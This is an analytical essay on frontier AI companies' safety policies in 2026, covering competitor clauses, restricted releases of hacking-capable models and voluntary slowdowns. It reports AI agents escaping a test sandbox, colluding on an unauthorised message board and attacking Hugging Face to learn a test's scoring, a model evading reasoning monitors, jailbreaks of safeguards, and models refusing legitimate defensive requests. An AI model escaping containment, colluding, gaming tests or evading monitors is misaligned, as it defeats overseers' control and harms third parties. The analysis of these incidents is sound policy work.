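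The appendix may soon matter. A model counts as highly capable if it crosses Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research, for example by contributing to a doubling in the pace of AI progress. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic determined on 10 November 2026 that it had met this threshold, based on what it expected from future models. Anthropic would probably struggle to show clear evidence of a lead because OpenAI and Google are so close.

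Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, gave a further reason for the change. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* quotes him as saying that the old rules created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked dangerous capabilities. Admitting that a model had crossed a threshold could force an expensive slowdown while competitors kept building. Karnofsky did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements under this pressure. But two weeks before the change, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automated research, and conceded that such decisions were becoming harder and more subjective than it would like.

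Gallagher, whose group The Midas Project tracks companies' safety promises, replies that critics predicted this. In 2024 Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient, because investors and suppliers of computing power would not tolerate the cost. Nathan Calvin, another critic, listed the change among reasons to doubt Anthropic's commitment to safety. Dario Amodei answered by listing costly choices the company had made, including strict biology filters and the delay of Mythos, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

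Gallagher thinks the old policy failed because it applied to Anthropic alone, which is close to Anthropic's own explanation. Both want outsiders to judge whether developers' safety measures are adequate, but they disagree about what a company should do until that happens.

Karnofsky's point about pressure is a good argument against letting a company judge whether it has crossed its own thresholds. Anthropic still makes those judgements under version 3.0, but the policy reduces the pressure by making less depend on them. Anthropic reported in August that risks from its models were low. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold. Under version 3.0, such a disagreement does not by itself oblige Anthropic to stop.

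### Why matching a rival can seem harmless

The argument for competitor clauses is that a second dangerous model adds little risk once the first is available. Suppose 100 people a year try to use AI for a serious attack. They succeed 20% of the time with developer A's lightly protected model and 2% of the time with developer B's. Without A's model, two attacks a year would succeed. With both models on sale, 20 would succeed, assuming all 100 attackers know about A's model and can easily switch to it.

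B's safeguards then make no difference. Twenty attacks still succeed whether B lowers its safeguards to A's level or spends another billion dollars making its model impossible to misuse. B might do more good by spending the money on defences against A's model.

Strong safeguards can also be expensive. OpenAI's new system for monitoring its most capable models adds about 20% to the computing they need, according to Constantin. A company that pays for this extra computing while its rivals do not must charge more, earn less or serve fewer people. If it falls behind as a result, it will have less money for safety research and less influence over what others do.

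A clause that requires disclosure is also more honest than some alternatives. If OpenAI lowers its safety requirements under the clause, it must say so publicly. Without such a clause, a company under the same pressure might quietly reinterpret its own rules.

### Where the argument breaks down

Williams and colleagues accept that the argument is intuitively reasonable but doubt that companies can tell when it applies. A company would have to show that its rival's model had crossed a danger threshold, that the rival's safeguards were weaker, and that lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase total risk.

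Companies find it hard to assess the risks of even their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it added stronger protections without having established whether the model needed them. A rival's model is harder to assess because its published test results may be incomplete or exaggerated, and companies often use tests whose results cannot be compared.

A rival's safeguards may be harder still to assess, because someone with an ordinary user account cannot see all of them. Two companies can also achieve the same protection by different methods, so a rival that lacks a particular filter may have another safeguard that does the same job. Even when Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models with permission in 2025, faults in their own test setups affected the results.

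The attack example also relied on generous assumptions. Suppose 30 of the 100 attackers stay with B's model because they already use it or have never heard of A's. While B keeps its safeguards, 14 attacks succeed through A's model and an average of 0.6 through B's, or 14.6 in all. If B weakens its safeguards to A's level, the total rises to 20, an increase of 37%.

Attackers may also gain by using two models together, since each may be better at a different part of the work. If access to both without strong safeguards raised an attacker's chance of success from 20% to 25%, B's decision would add five successful attacks per 100 attempts, even if everyone already knew about A. Williams and colleagues think a second model would probably give attackers some extra help.

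Accidents differ from deliberate misuse because ordinary users don't look for the least protected model. Suppose developer A has 100 million users and weak safeguards, while developer B has 300 million users and strong ones. Weak safeguards lead to ten serious accidents a year per million users, and strong ones lead to two. A's users then have 1,000 accidents a year and B's have 600. If B weakens its safeguards to match A's, the yearly total rises from 1,600 to 4,000.

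B might weaken its safeguards to keep customers from moving to A, which is less safe, but this would not reduce accidents as long as the total number of users stays the same. If 50 million of B's users moved to A, total accidents would rise to 2,000. If all of them moved, the total would be 4,000, the same as if B had matched A's safeguards.

Many of the accidents that Williams and colleagues mention, such as bad health advice, fall outside these clauses. OpenAI's framework covers biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that improves itself, and Anthropic's covers catastrophic risks. But some accidents are within scope, such as when OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face without a malicious user directing them. Such incidents should become more common as more people run capable agents with weak monitoring.

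The same is true of loss of control. If each of two models independently has a 1% chance of causing a disaster, the chance that at least one causes a disaster is 1.99%, nearly double. The risk could be higher if escaped models interacted. B's restraint therefore still helps when a rival is reckless, as in Gan's model.

Even a company that judged all this correctly could help lower standards across the industry, because small increases in risk add up. Williams and colleagues contrast the companies' approach with European transport regulation, which also compares new systems with existing ones but requires new ones to be at least as safe as the state of the art. They find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to accept weaker safety measures because a competitor had killed more passengers.

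A company that lowers its safeguards may also face lawsuits. It would struggle to claim that a harm was unforeseeable if it had introduced a safeguard against that harm and then removed it. It also could not always escape liability by arguing that a rival's model would have caused the harm anyway. Williams and colleagues compare this to a worker who breathes asbestos at five mines, where exposure at any two would have caused the disease. No single mine's precautions would have saved the worker, but courts in some jurisdictions would hold every mine liable. The risk of such judgments might restrain a company more than its own policy does.

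### How one mistake can lower everyone's safeguards

Suppose developers B and C each block 95% of harmful requests. Each has a safety policy that lets it lower its safeguards if the other's are weaker, as long as it still blocks one percentage point more than it believes the other does.

B tests C's model and concludes that it blocks only 85%. This estimate is too low because B cannot see that C also catches many attackers by monitoring their accounts. B lowers its own figure to 86%. C then measures B's safeguards correctly and lowers its own figure to 87%. B cannot lower its figure again because it is already below C's.

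A single mistake has therefore raised the share of harmful requests that get through from 5% to 14% at B and 13% at C, although neither company broke its rules. If B checks again, it will find that C blocks 87% of harmful requests, which is close to B's original estimate. B may never discover that it was wrong, because C weakened its safeguards only in response to B's mistake.

Repeated mistakes are worse. If each company always underestimates the other by ten points, the decline continues:

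| Who acts | What it believes the other blocks | Its new level | Harmful requests it lets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 85% | 86% | 14% |
| C | 76% | 77% | 23% |
| B | 67% | 68% | 32% |
| C | 58% | 59% | 41% |

If each company underestimates the other's safeguards by *e* points and keeps its own *m* points above that estimate, its new level is the other's true level minus *e* plus *m*. Safeguards keep falling as long as *e* is larger than *m*. OpenAI's requirement to stay more protective than its rival therefore works only as well as OpenAI can measure the rival's safeguards. If the error is ten points, a margin of one would not stop the decline, but a margin of ten would.

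A fixed floor would work even if the companies could not measure each other's safeguards. If neither could ever go below 90%, both would stop there. OpenAI's floor, however, moves with its rival's safeguards. Anthropic has something closer to a fixed floor for one danger, because it plans to keep protections at least as strong as its current ones against people with basic technical training who want to make chemical or biological weapons. But Anthropic's board can change the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

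Disclosure helps most if it comes before the change. If B announced that it believed C blocked only 85%, C could correct the mistake by showing B the account monitoring. A later announcement might do harm, because C would learn that B had lowered its safeguards and could use that as a reason to lower its own. OpenAI's clause does not require advance notice. Anthropic's disclosures appear in its risk reports, which can be months apart.

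An outside evaluator with access to both companies could find the error before either acted on it. OpenAI's clause, however, leaves OpenAI to confirm that the rival's safeguards are weaker. Anthropic must get an outside review of a risk report that covers highly capable models and has significant redactions, but the reviewer might know nothing about competitors' safeguards. The confidentiality rules that keep evaluators from sharing one company's secrets with another also make it difficult for them to check one company's claims about the other.

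Developers also need to restore their safeguards when the reason for lowering them disappears. Suppose B has matched A, and A then improves its filters until only 2% of attacks succeed. If B does nothing, attackers move to B's model and 20 attacks still succeed. If B automatically restores its old safeguards, only two succeed. None of the clauses Williams and colleagues quote includes automatic reversal, although Anthropic must make its case again in each new risk report.

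An expiry date might not be enough to undo B's mistake. When B's exception expired, B could renew it by truthfully citing C's weak safeguards, and C could renew its own by citing B's. Both would need to return to 95% once anyone showed that B's first measurement was wrong.

### Whether anyone has used a clause

Williams and colleagues discuss what these clauses might do but give no example of a company using one. In July 2026 Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared, in which a careful developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, had "not yet arisen".

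Use of OpenAI's clause would be the easiest to detect, because the company would have to announce it. At Meta or Microsoft, the comparison with rivals could affect a model's risk rating without any outsider noticing. OpenAI would also struggle to meet its own standard of proof, because it can hardly confirm rigorously that a rival's safeguards are weaker if it doesn't know what standards the rival applies. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it decided to suspend training of its most capable models without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. In September 2026, OpenAI was strengthening its safeguard requirements for Astra rather than weakening them.

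Companies can also weaken their safeguards without a competitor clause. According to Gallagher, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 after rating it High for hacking, and acknowledged that the model's protections might not appear to meet the framework's standard. OpenAI argued that the wording was ambiguous and that the stricter safeguards applied only to models that could also act autonomously for long periods. Outside critics disagreed, but nobody had the authority to settle the question before the release.

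xAI had no competitor clause, but it had a numerical limit. In August 2025 it adopted a rule against deploying any model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%, and explained that the limit did not apply because the model was for coding.

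## Restricted releases and whether rivals copy them

Competitor clauses allow companies to weaken their safeguards when a rival's are weak. A precaution can also spread without an agreement, if rivals notice it and find that not having it loses them recruits, customers or good press. In 2026 the main test of this was how companies released models capable of hacking. Anthropic and OpenAI both eventually reserved their least restricted models for vetted users, though government pressure and commercial interest were part of the reason.

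### The "race to the top"

Anthropic's founders built the company on the idea that precautions can spread. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls this the "Race to the Top": a company shows that a responsible practice is possible, and market-like forces push other companies to adopt it. Rivals can use safety techniques that Anthropic publishes, good practices attract talented staff, and detailed risk reports help the public oversee the industry. Amodei distinguishes this from rushing to build safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI.

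Amodei's main evidence comes from recruitment. When a candidate joins because of a responsible practice, he asks them to explain this to the companies they turned down. After a few candidates have done so, he writes, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. Customers and journalists sometimes have a similar effect.

He names neither the practices nor the companies, so outsiders cannot check this. But the companies do compete for staff. Tech Trenches' *When Announcements Replace Innovation*, a newsletter article critical of OpenAI, cites 2025 figures from the investment firm SignalFire showing that OpenAI's engineers were eight times as likely to leave for Anthropic as Anthropic's were to leave for OpenAI. The figures don't show that safety was the reason, and Anthropic's fast-growing sales and valuation could also have attracted them. On thezvi, Mowshowitz welcomes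 the recruitment effect but worries that candidates may praise a practice mainly to fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead its rivals about what recruits want.

Rewards of this kind change the payoffs in Askell and colleagues' game. In the earlier example, B earned 3 if both companies cooperated, 0 if it cooperated alone, 4 if it defected alone and 1 if both defected, so it always did better by defecting. If recruits and customers give a bonus of 1.5 to a company that is more careful than its rival, B does better by cooperating only if it thinks C has less than a one in three chance of cooperating. If C is more likely than that to cooperate, B does better by defecting, because being careful probably won't set it apart from C and earn it the bonus.

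Public criticism can remove that temptation. If criticism lowers the payoff for being the only careless company by 1.5, defecting alone yields 2.5 instead of 4, and B does better by cooperating whatever C does. In this example, praise for the first company to take a precaution is enough to start the practice, but keeping it going also requires criticism of a company that is the only one not taking it.

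Amodei concedes the main objection to his strategy, which is that a leading company speeds up the whole field even as it does more to raise other companies' standards. He thinks Anthropic has handled this tension imperfectly but that its record still supports the strategy. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence in order to race to the top, and so encourages its rivals to do both. He thinks this is a bad trade because even Anthropic's standards are far too low. Amodei accepts that a company can also set an example from second place, but says this works less well.

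Nobody has measured how much Anthropic speeds up the arrival of dangerous models by competing at the frontier, or how much safer its rivals have become by copying it. Restricted release is one of the better arguments for leading, because a company six months behind could not give defenders a head start by holding its model back.

### How Anthropic restricted Mythos

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not release it to the public (Willison, 2026). The company argued that the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the industry needed time to prepare.

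Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* describes who could use the model. The eleven outside launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation and Google, a direct rival. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. The price was $25 per million tokens (short pieces of text) sent to the model and $125 per million it produced, but Anthropic committed up to $100 million in credits to cover participants' use. AI Central's *The "Safety" Cartel* describes an antitrust objection to the exclusive access.

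By early June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic then added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including power, water and healthcare providers, each of which first had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. It expected many other AI companies to have similar models within six to twelve months. Defenders were now finding flaws faster than they could verify, disclose and repair them, and users remain exposed to a flaw until it is repaired.

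On 9 June, after the public had waited 63 days, Anthropic released a model of this class to them as Fable 5. It kept the less restricted version, Mythos 5, for vetted partners. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that organisations spent much of the wait lobbying Anthropic for access.

### What OpenAI did with its own models

OpenAI had started vetting users two months before Glasswing, so it did not take the basic idea from Glasswing. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (5 February 2026) describes a pilot for GPT-5.3-Codex. The model's safeguards could block legitimate security work, so OpenAI offered verified professionals easier access. Researchers who needed a more permissive model could ask to join an invitation-only programme.

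A week after Glasswing began, OpenAI announced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 with fewer restrictions on sensitive security work. It planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams to the wider programme, but at first only vetted security companies, organisations and researchers would get the new model. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) quotes an OpenAI researcher, Fouad Matin, saying that nobody should be "picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity. OpenAI had probably been preparing the model before Glasswing began, since a week is very little time to train and test a new version, but Glasswing may still have affected when OpenAI announced it and how it promoted it. By the following week, OpenAI was demonstrating the model to about 50 US government cyber defenders, according to Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber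 product* (2026).

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, openly scorned Anthropic's approach. *Open Platforms Beat Power Plays* quotes him comparing it to announcing a bomb and then selling the targets a shelter. On 30 April he said OpenAI's next security model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, would go first "to critical cyber defenders". AIChief's *After dissing Anthropic for limiting Mythos, OpenAI restricts access to Cyber, too* presented this as a reversal.

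This was only partly a reversal, because Anthropic had withheld the whole model, whereas OpenAI withheld a more permissive version of a model already on sale. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) says the new version was not meant to be much more capable than GPT-5.5. In OpenAI's example, GPT-5.5 by default refused to write an exploit for a published flaw, but it wrote one for a verified defender to use in a test environment. GPT-5.5-Cyber would also run the exploit against a live system.

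In June, Anthropic released Fable and Mythos as two versions of one model, an arrangement much like OpenAI's. Any copying may therefore have gone in both directions. The two companies also had the same problem at about the same time, and could have reached similar answers independently.

OpenAI later tightened its conditions for access while letting approved users do more. *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) introduced two levels of access on 10 August. Daybreak Blue removes the outer filters from general models for approved defenders, and Daybreak Red adds specialised security models. The conditions include identity checks, monitoring, limits on use and legal attestations, and individual users have needed hardware security keys since 1 September.

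GPT-5.6-Cyber, available through Red, completed 95.0% of the advanced hacking requests in OpenAI's test. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% with its ordinary safeguards and 2.0% through Blue. The previous security model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, completed 57.3%, and researchers had complained about its refusals. At the highest access level, the model therefore refuses very little, and safety depends heavily on how well OpenAI vets users and detects misuse afterwards.

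### Restrictions that came from the government

On 12 June, three days after Fable 5's launch, the US government used export controls to bar all foreign nationals, including Anthropic employees, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality immediately, so it switched both models off for everyone.

Amazon researchers had found a way round Fable's safeguards, and the government had learned of their report. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic objected that the method was narrow and that other public models could do the same. It warned that applying the same standard to every developer would stop practically all new releases. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company still trained a new filter, which blocked the method more than 99% of the time but wrongly flagged more ordinary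 coding requests. Both it and Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026) report that the government lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable returned the next day.

OpenAI faced no similar order. On 22 June it updated GPT-5.5-Cyber, which scored 85.6% on CyberGym, a test of reproducing known software flaws. Mythos 5 scored 83.8%. Axios's *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* (2026) did not establish why the government treated the companies differently, but mentioned reports of personality clashes between Anthropic and the administration.

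Four days later OpenAI limited the launch of its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says the company did this at the government's request, and that such a process should not become the long-term default. Altman said OpenAI had planned an open launch, according to Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Quartz (2026) reported that general release began on 9 July, after the administration approved it.

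The GPT-5.6 restriction is therefore poor evidence that rivals copy precautions. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, thinks the government's treatment of Anthropic was an implicit threat to other developers. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) likewise describes the government's nominally voluntary testing programme as a preapproval system. If they are right, OpenAI responded to what had happened to Anthropic out of concern about the government, not because Anthropic had set a good example.

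### How OpenAI released Astra

OpenAI's next major model, GPT-6 Astra, is a better example of a company restraining itself. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the "Critical" level for hacking in its Preparedness Framework. A model reaches that level if, without human help, it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal.

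On 1 September OpenAI confirmed that Astra met this standard, the first of its models to do so. In one expert-led test, Astra built an attack that took over a computer when its browser opened a file. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI had delayed the release by some weeks, partly because of a pause after the Hugging Face break-in and partly to strengthen its safeguards. In jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden hacking requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

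OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, less than four weeks after its first warning. Selected organisations got it first, and paying customers were to follow within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). At first, only a small group of testers, including the US government, could use its full hacking abilities. Vetted defenders were to get access later through Daybreak Blue.

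OpenAI responded to its highest danger rating by limiting some uses of Astra and delaying the rest for a few weeks. It relied partly on monitoring the model's written reasoning for unauthorised actions, but OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor. Astra sometimes evaded the monitors when testers told it to.

| What the developer restricted | Dates in 2026 | Length | Main cause |
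|---|---|---|---|
| All public use of a Mythos-class model | 7 April to 9 June | 63 days | Anthropic's decision |
| All use of Fable 5 | 12 June to 1 July | 19 days | Export-control order |
| General use of GPT-5.6 | 26 June to 9 July | 13 days | Government request |
| General use of Astra | Until September | A few weeks' delay | OpenAI's decision |
| Mythos models with fewer safeguards | From 7 April, continuing in November | More than seven months | Anthropic's decision, apart from the June order |

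The public waited at most about two months for any of these models, but Anthropic kept the versions with fewer safeguards restricted for much longer. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* shows that the company still required users to pass verification in November, although it had opened applications to security teams and life scientists and cut the price to $8 and $40 per million tokens.

OpenAI's safety framework, first published in 2023, is enough to explain the restrictions on Astra without any copying of rivals. The government may also have had some influence, since OpenAI planned to have agencies test the model and the administration would not publish its own framework for new releases.

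The best evidence of copying is in smaller details, such as how companies handle jailbreaks. On 30 June Anthropic announced a team to monitor jailbreak reports around the clock. It also proposed a scale, drafted with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, for rating jailbreaks by how much they add to existing tools, how many kinds of attack they allow, how easy they are to use and how hard they are to find. By 1 September OpenAI also had a round-the-clock programme and was working with industry partners on a common rating system. However, OpenAI may have started either effort before June, and developing a shared scale is joint action rather than copying.

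Both companies also make money from vetted access. Forlini reports that OpenAI considers sales to cyber defenders a critical source of revenue, and Axios observed that selective access lets both companies limit dangerous abilities while still selling them. These programmes are little evidence of whether a rival would copy a precaution that only cost it money, because a precaution that creates a product is unusually easy to copy.

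Strict safeguards can drive away the people they are meant to help. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face tried to defend itself using Anthropic's models, but the models refused its requests, so it used a Chinese open-weight model instead. Similar experiences could lead customers to choose less cautious developers, which would push developers to compete by loosening safeguards rather than strengthening them.

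### Kimi K3.1 Pro and releases that nobody can recall

Vetting, filters and monitoring work only while the developer controls the model. Moonshot, a Chinese company, publishes its models' weights, so it needed a precaution that would still work on other people's computers. It removed cyberattack material from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released on 23 October 2026.

Even a modest loss of skill could matter in a long attack. Suppose, hypothetically, that filtering lowers a model's success rate on single hacking tasks from 90% to 80%, and an attack requires five such tasks in a row. If success at one task does not affect the next, the unfiltered model would complete all five 59% of the time and the filtered one 33%. But an attacker running the model privately can try again, and no company can cut off their access.

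Filtering training data can probably remove only part of a model's hacking ability, because much of that ability comes from general skill with software. Anthropic attributes Mythos Preview's strength in security to its ability to understand and modify complex code. Moonshot could filter out descriptions of attacks, but removing programming as well would ruin the product.

Filtering still has an advantage over training a model to refuse, because a user must find suitable material and train the model on it instead of removing a refusal to recover knowledge the model already has. This makes misuse harder, especially for people with little skill or computing power. A well-funded group could probably still do it, so a developer would need to test how easily others can restore the missing knowledge before publishing the weights.

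Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, twelve days after launch. It could still have changed its mind during that time, but the delay was too short for software makers to repair many flaws. OpenAI staged an open release much more slowly in 2019, publishing increasingly large versions of its early language model GPT-2 between February and November.

The precaution does not seem to have hurt Moonshot much, since Kimi K3.1 Pro was still the best open-weight model in early December. Other open-weight developers could therefore take the same precaution without much disadvantage, but their customers might prefer a model with the missing skills. It is too soon to know whether they will.

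### Criticism of xAI after Grok 4

Public criticism is most likely to work when a company has skipped a simple step that its rivals already take. xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 without a system card. Within about a week, researchers at two competitors had publicly objected (TechCrunch, *OpenAI and Anthropic researchers decry 'reckless' safety culture at Elon Musk's xAI*, 2025). Boaz Barak of OpenAI called xAI's handling of safety "completely irresponsible". Samuel Marks of Anthropic called the launch reckless, though he acknowledged that other developers' practices had problems too.

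The criticism of xAI was easier to dismiss because other developers had also failed to publish safety reports on time or at all. OpenAI had released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model, and Google had published its report on Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks late. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, replied that the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities, but xAI had not published the results.

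On 20 August, six weeks after the launch, xAI published a model card for Grok 4 that covered misuse, dishonesty and potentially dangerous knowledge. It then published cards for Grok 4 Fast in September and Grok 4.1 in November. The company had adopted the practice its critics wanted, at least for those models.

Criticism from competitors may not have been the main reason xAI published the missing card on 20 August. European Union rules for general-purpose models had begun to apply on 2 August, and xAI had just agreed to sign the safety chapter of the accompanying code of practice. On 20 August it also published the finished safety framework it had promised months earlier. The criticism probably made the missing card more embarrassing, but nobody outside xAI can separate its effect from that of the legal pressure.

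A model card is also among the easiest precautions to copy, because a company can publish one without changing or delaying its model. xAI released Grok Code Fast 1 about a week later, even though it exceeded the company's new limit for dishonesty.

### When a rival's release makes a company hurry

OpenAI's reaction to Google's Gemini 3 shows how fast a developer can move when a rival threatens its sales. On 1 December 2025 Altman declared a "code red" in a memo to staff, after Gemini 3 beat OpenAI's GPT-5.1 on important benchmarks. He had told employees privately that Google's model could cause "economic headwinds" for the company. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December, two to three weeks ahead of schedule, according to Tech Trenches, which draws partly on reports by The Wall Street Journal and The Information.

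OpenAI launched early in response to the quality of Gemini 3, which was not a risky release in the sense of having dangerous abilities that its safeguards could not contain. The early launch alone does not show that OpenAI skipped safety tests, but a company that brings a launch forward by two or three weeks has less time to act on what its tests find.

Four months later, OpenAI responded to Anthropic's restricted release within a week by offering its own vetted access and promising to admit far more people. OpenAI had a competing product to offer both times. It gave up some weeks of sales by delaying Astra, but the delay did not visibly hold back its competitors. Axios noted that Anthropic, Meta and Google all announced updates to their leading models in the week Astra came out.

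## The slowdowns of July to December 2026

OpenAI's delay of Astra was part of a wider slowdown that began after the company's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. In the following months, OpenAI halted some of its training twice and cancelled a model, Anthropic postponed a training run, and the leaders of four rival developers publicly agreed that the industry should move more slowly. This is the most extensive real case so far of developers holding back without a binding rule, although they kept launching stronger models throughout.

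### The break-in and the employees' statement

The attack on Hugging Face began during an OpenAI test of how well GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased model could exploit software flaws. OpenAI had made the models less likely to refuse such tasks. According to OpenAI's account, summarised in The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, the models became extremely focused on solving the test, escaped their closed environment to a machine with internet access, and attacked Hugging Face in search of the solutions. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that they also hacked four other services, which OpenAI did not name.

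METR investigated the attack and reported in August that it had been a group effort. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI believed it had isolated from one another had been communicating on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they mainly wanted to learn how OpenAI scored the test, rather than steal the answers. OpenAI could close the hole in its network fairly quickly, but stopping agents from cooperating against their instructions is harder. Rivals had good reason to worry that their own agents might do the same.

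More than 1,200 employees of frontier developers eventually signed a short statement, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research, but did not ask for a pause. They reasoned, much as in Askell and colleagues' game, that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone.

The signatories included Amodei and four other Anthropic co-founders, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and senior staff at Google DeepMind. Signing created no obligations, and the signatories disagreed about what should happen next. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. John Schulman of Thinking Machines wanted the laboratories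 to design the tools themselves before the government intervened.

The AI Daily Brief noted that critics accused the signatories of naivety about China and of trying to shape regulation in their own favour. Critics also complained that the industry was asking Washington to stop work that the industry could stop on its own. That complaint has some merit, because several signatories ran the companies or research departments doing the work they wanted help slowing.

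The two leading companies had already disagreed in June about who should act. Anthropic said it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or pausing development. OpenAI argued that democratic governments should set the rules, rather than private companies acting alone (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Two months later, OpenAI became the first of the two to slow down, without the other joining it.

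### OpenAI's first pause

On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the newest models it intended to release. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results. OpenAI was also delaying its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it trained on a smaller scale and gathered evidence about how its models behaved.

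OpenAI slowed development partly because of the break-in and partly to follow its own safety policy. Early evidence suggested that Astra might reach the Critical level for hacking, at which the policy required stronger safeguards before development could continue, according to ARY News' *OpenAI slows advanced AI development after cyberattack* (2026).

Altman did not make the pause conditional on what rivals did. He said the whole field would have to coordinate on safety standards, but that OpenAI "will act unilaterally in the meantime", as The Tribune's *OpenAI pauses frontier reinforcement learning* reported. The work would resume when OpenAI judged its own safeguards good enough. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, ten days after the announcement, but kept some smaller experiments on hold.

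OpenAI acknowledged significant costs and delays to its research, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). Many tasks had to wait until engineers moved them to more secure systems. OpenAI's new monitoring system also creates a continuing need for extra computing power. The system is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of suspicious activity. If the alert suggests a serious breach and staff cannot show within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to stop the activity.

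The pause came at a bad time commercially. OpenAI's revenue had risen from $5.7 billion in the first quarter to $6.7 billion in the second, but its operating loss had grown from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion, and some investors were disappointed, according to Yicai's *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (2026). Sceptics it quoted suspected that a "safety pause" could be an excuse for a training run that had gone badly, which outsiders could not rule out. Altman said the pause would affect later models, not the one about to launch, so even a real delay would not be visible for months.

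Anthropic did not follow at once. On 14 August it had said it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Less than a month later, Anthropic's chief executive called on the whole industry to slow down.

### Amodei's plan and the replies to it

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for his change of view. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was increasingly helping to build its own successors. The second was the Hugging Face break-in, which made him fear that within six to twelve months a similar swarm of more capable agents could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

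Amodei thought that calls for a pause in 2023 had made little sense, because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. With current models, he believed that an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the risk. He did not propose to halt training. He wanted companies to take enough time to make each model safe, with outside evaluators confirming that they had, and set out three steps:

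1. Every frontier developer admits embedded evaluators.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress. Some of this coordination is legally difficult, so it would need government support.
3. Democratic governments seek coordination with authoritarian ones, as far as each side can verify what the other does.

Anthropic committed itself only to the first step, which gives outsiders access but does not by itself slow anything. The steps that would limit speed depended on other companies and governments. Amodei also said that any slowdown by democratic countries should not exceed their lead over China. He later estimated that lead at six to twelve months, so even the high end of his estimate only reaches the low end of the extra time he wanted. In Gan's model, leaders whose followers rely on copying could wait somewhat longer than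 their lead.

Elon Musk, who had not joined earlier calls for a slowdown, replied "Dario is right" within about an hour, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Altman agreed an hour and a half later. That evening Demis Hassabis, by then chair of Google DeepMind, said the direction was correct but the details needed work. None of the three named a date, a limit or a model that their company would hold back, so outsiders had nothing to check.

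In an interview released that same Saturday, however, Altman said OpenAI would forgo selling shares to the public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company. Outsiders could check whether OpenAI kept to this, but not whether safety was the reason.

### OpenAI's second pause

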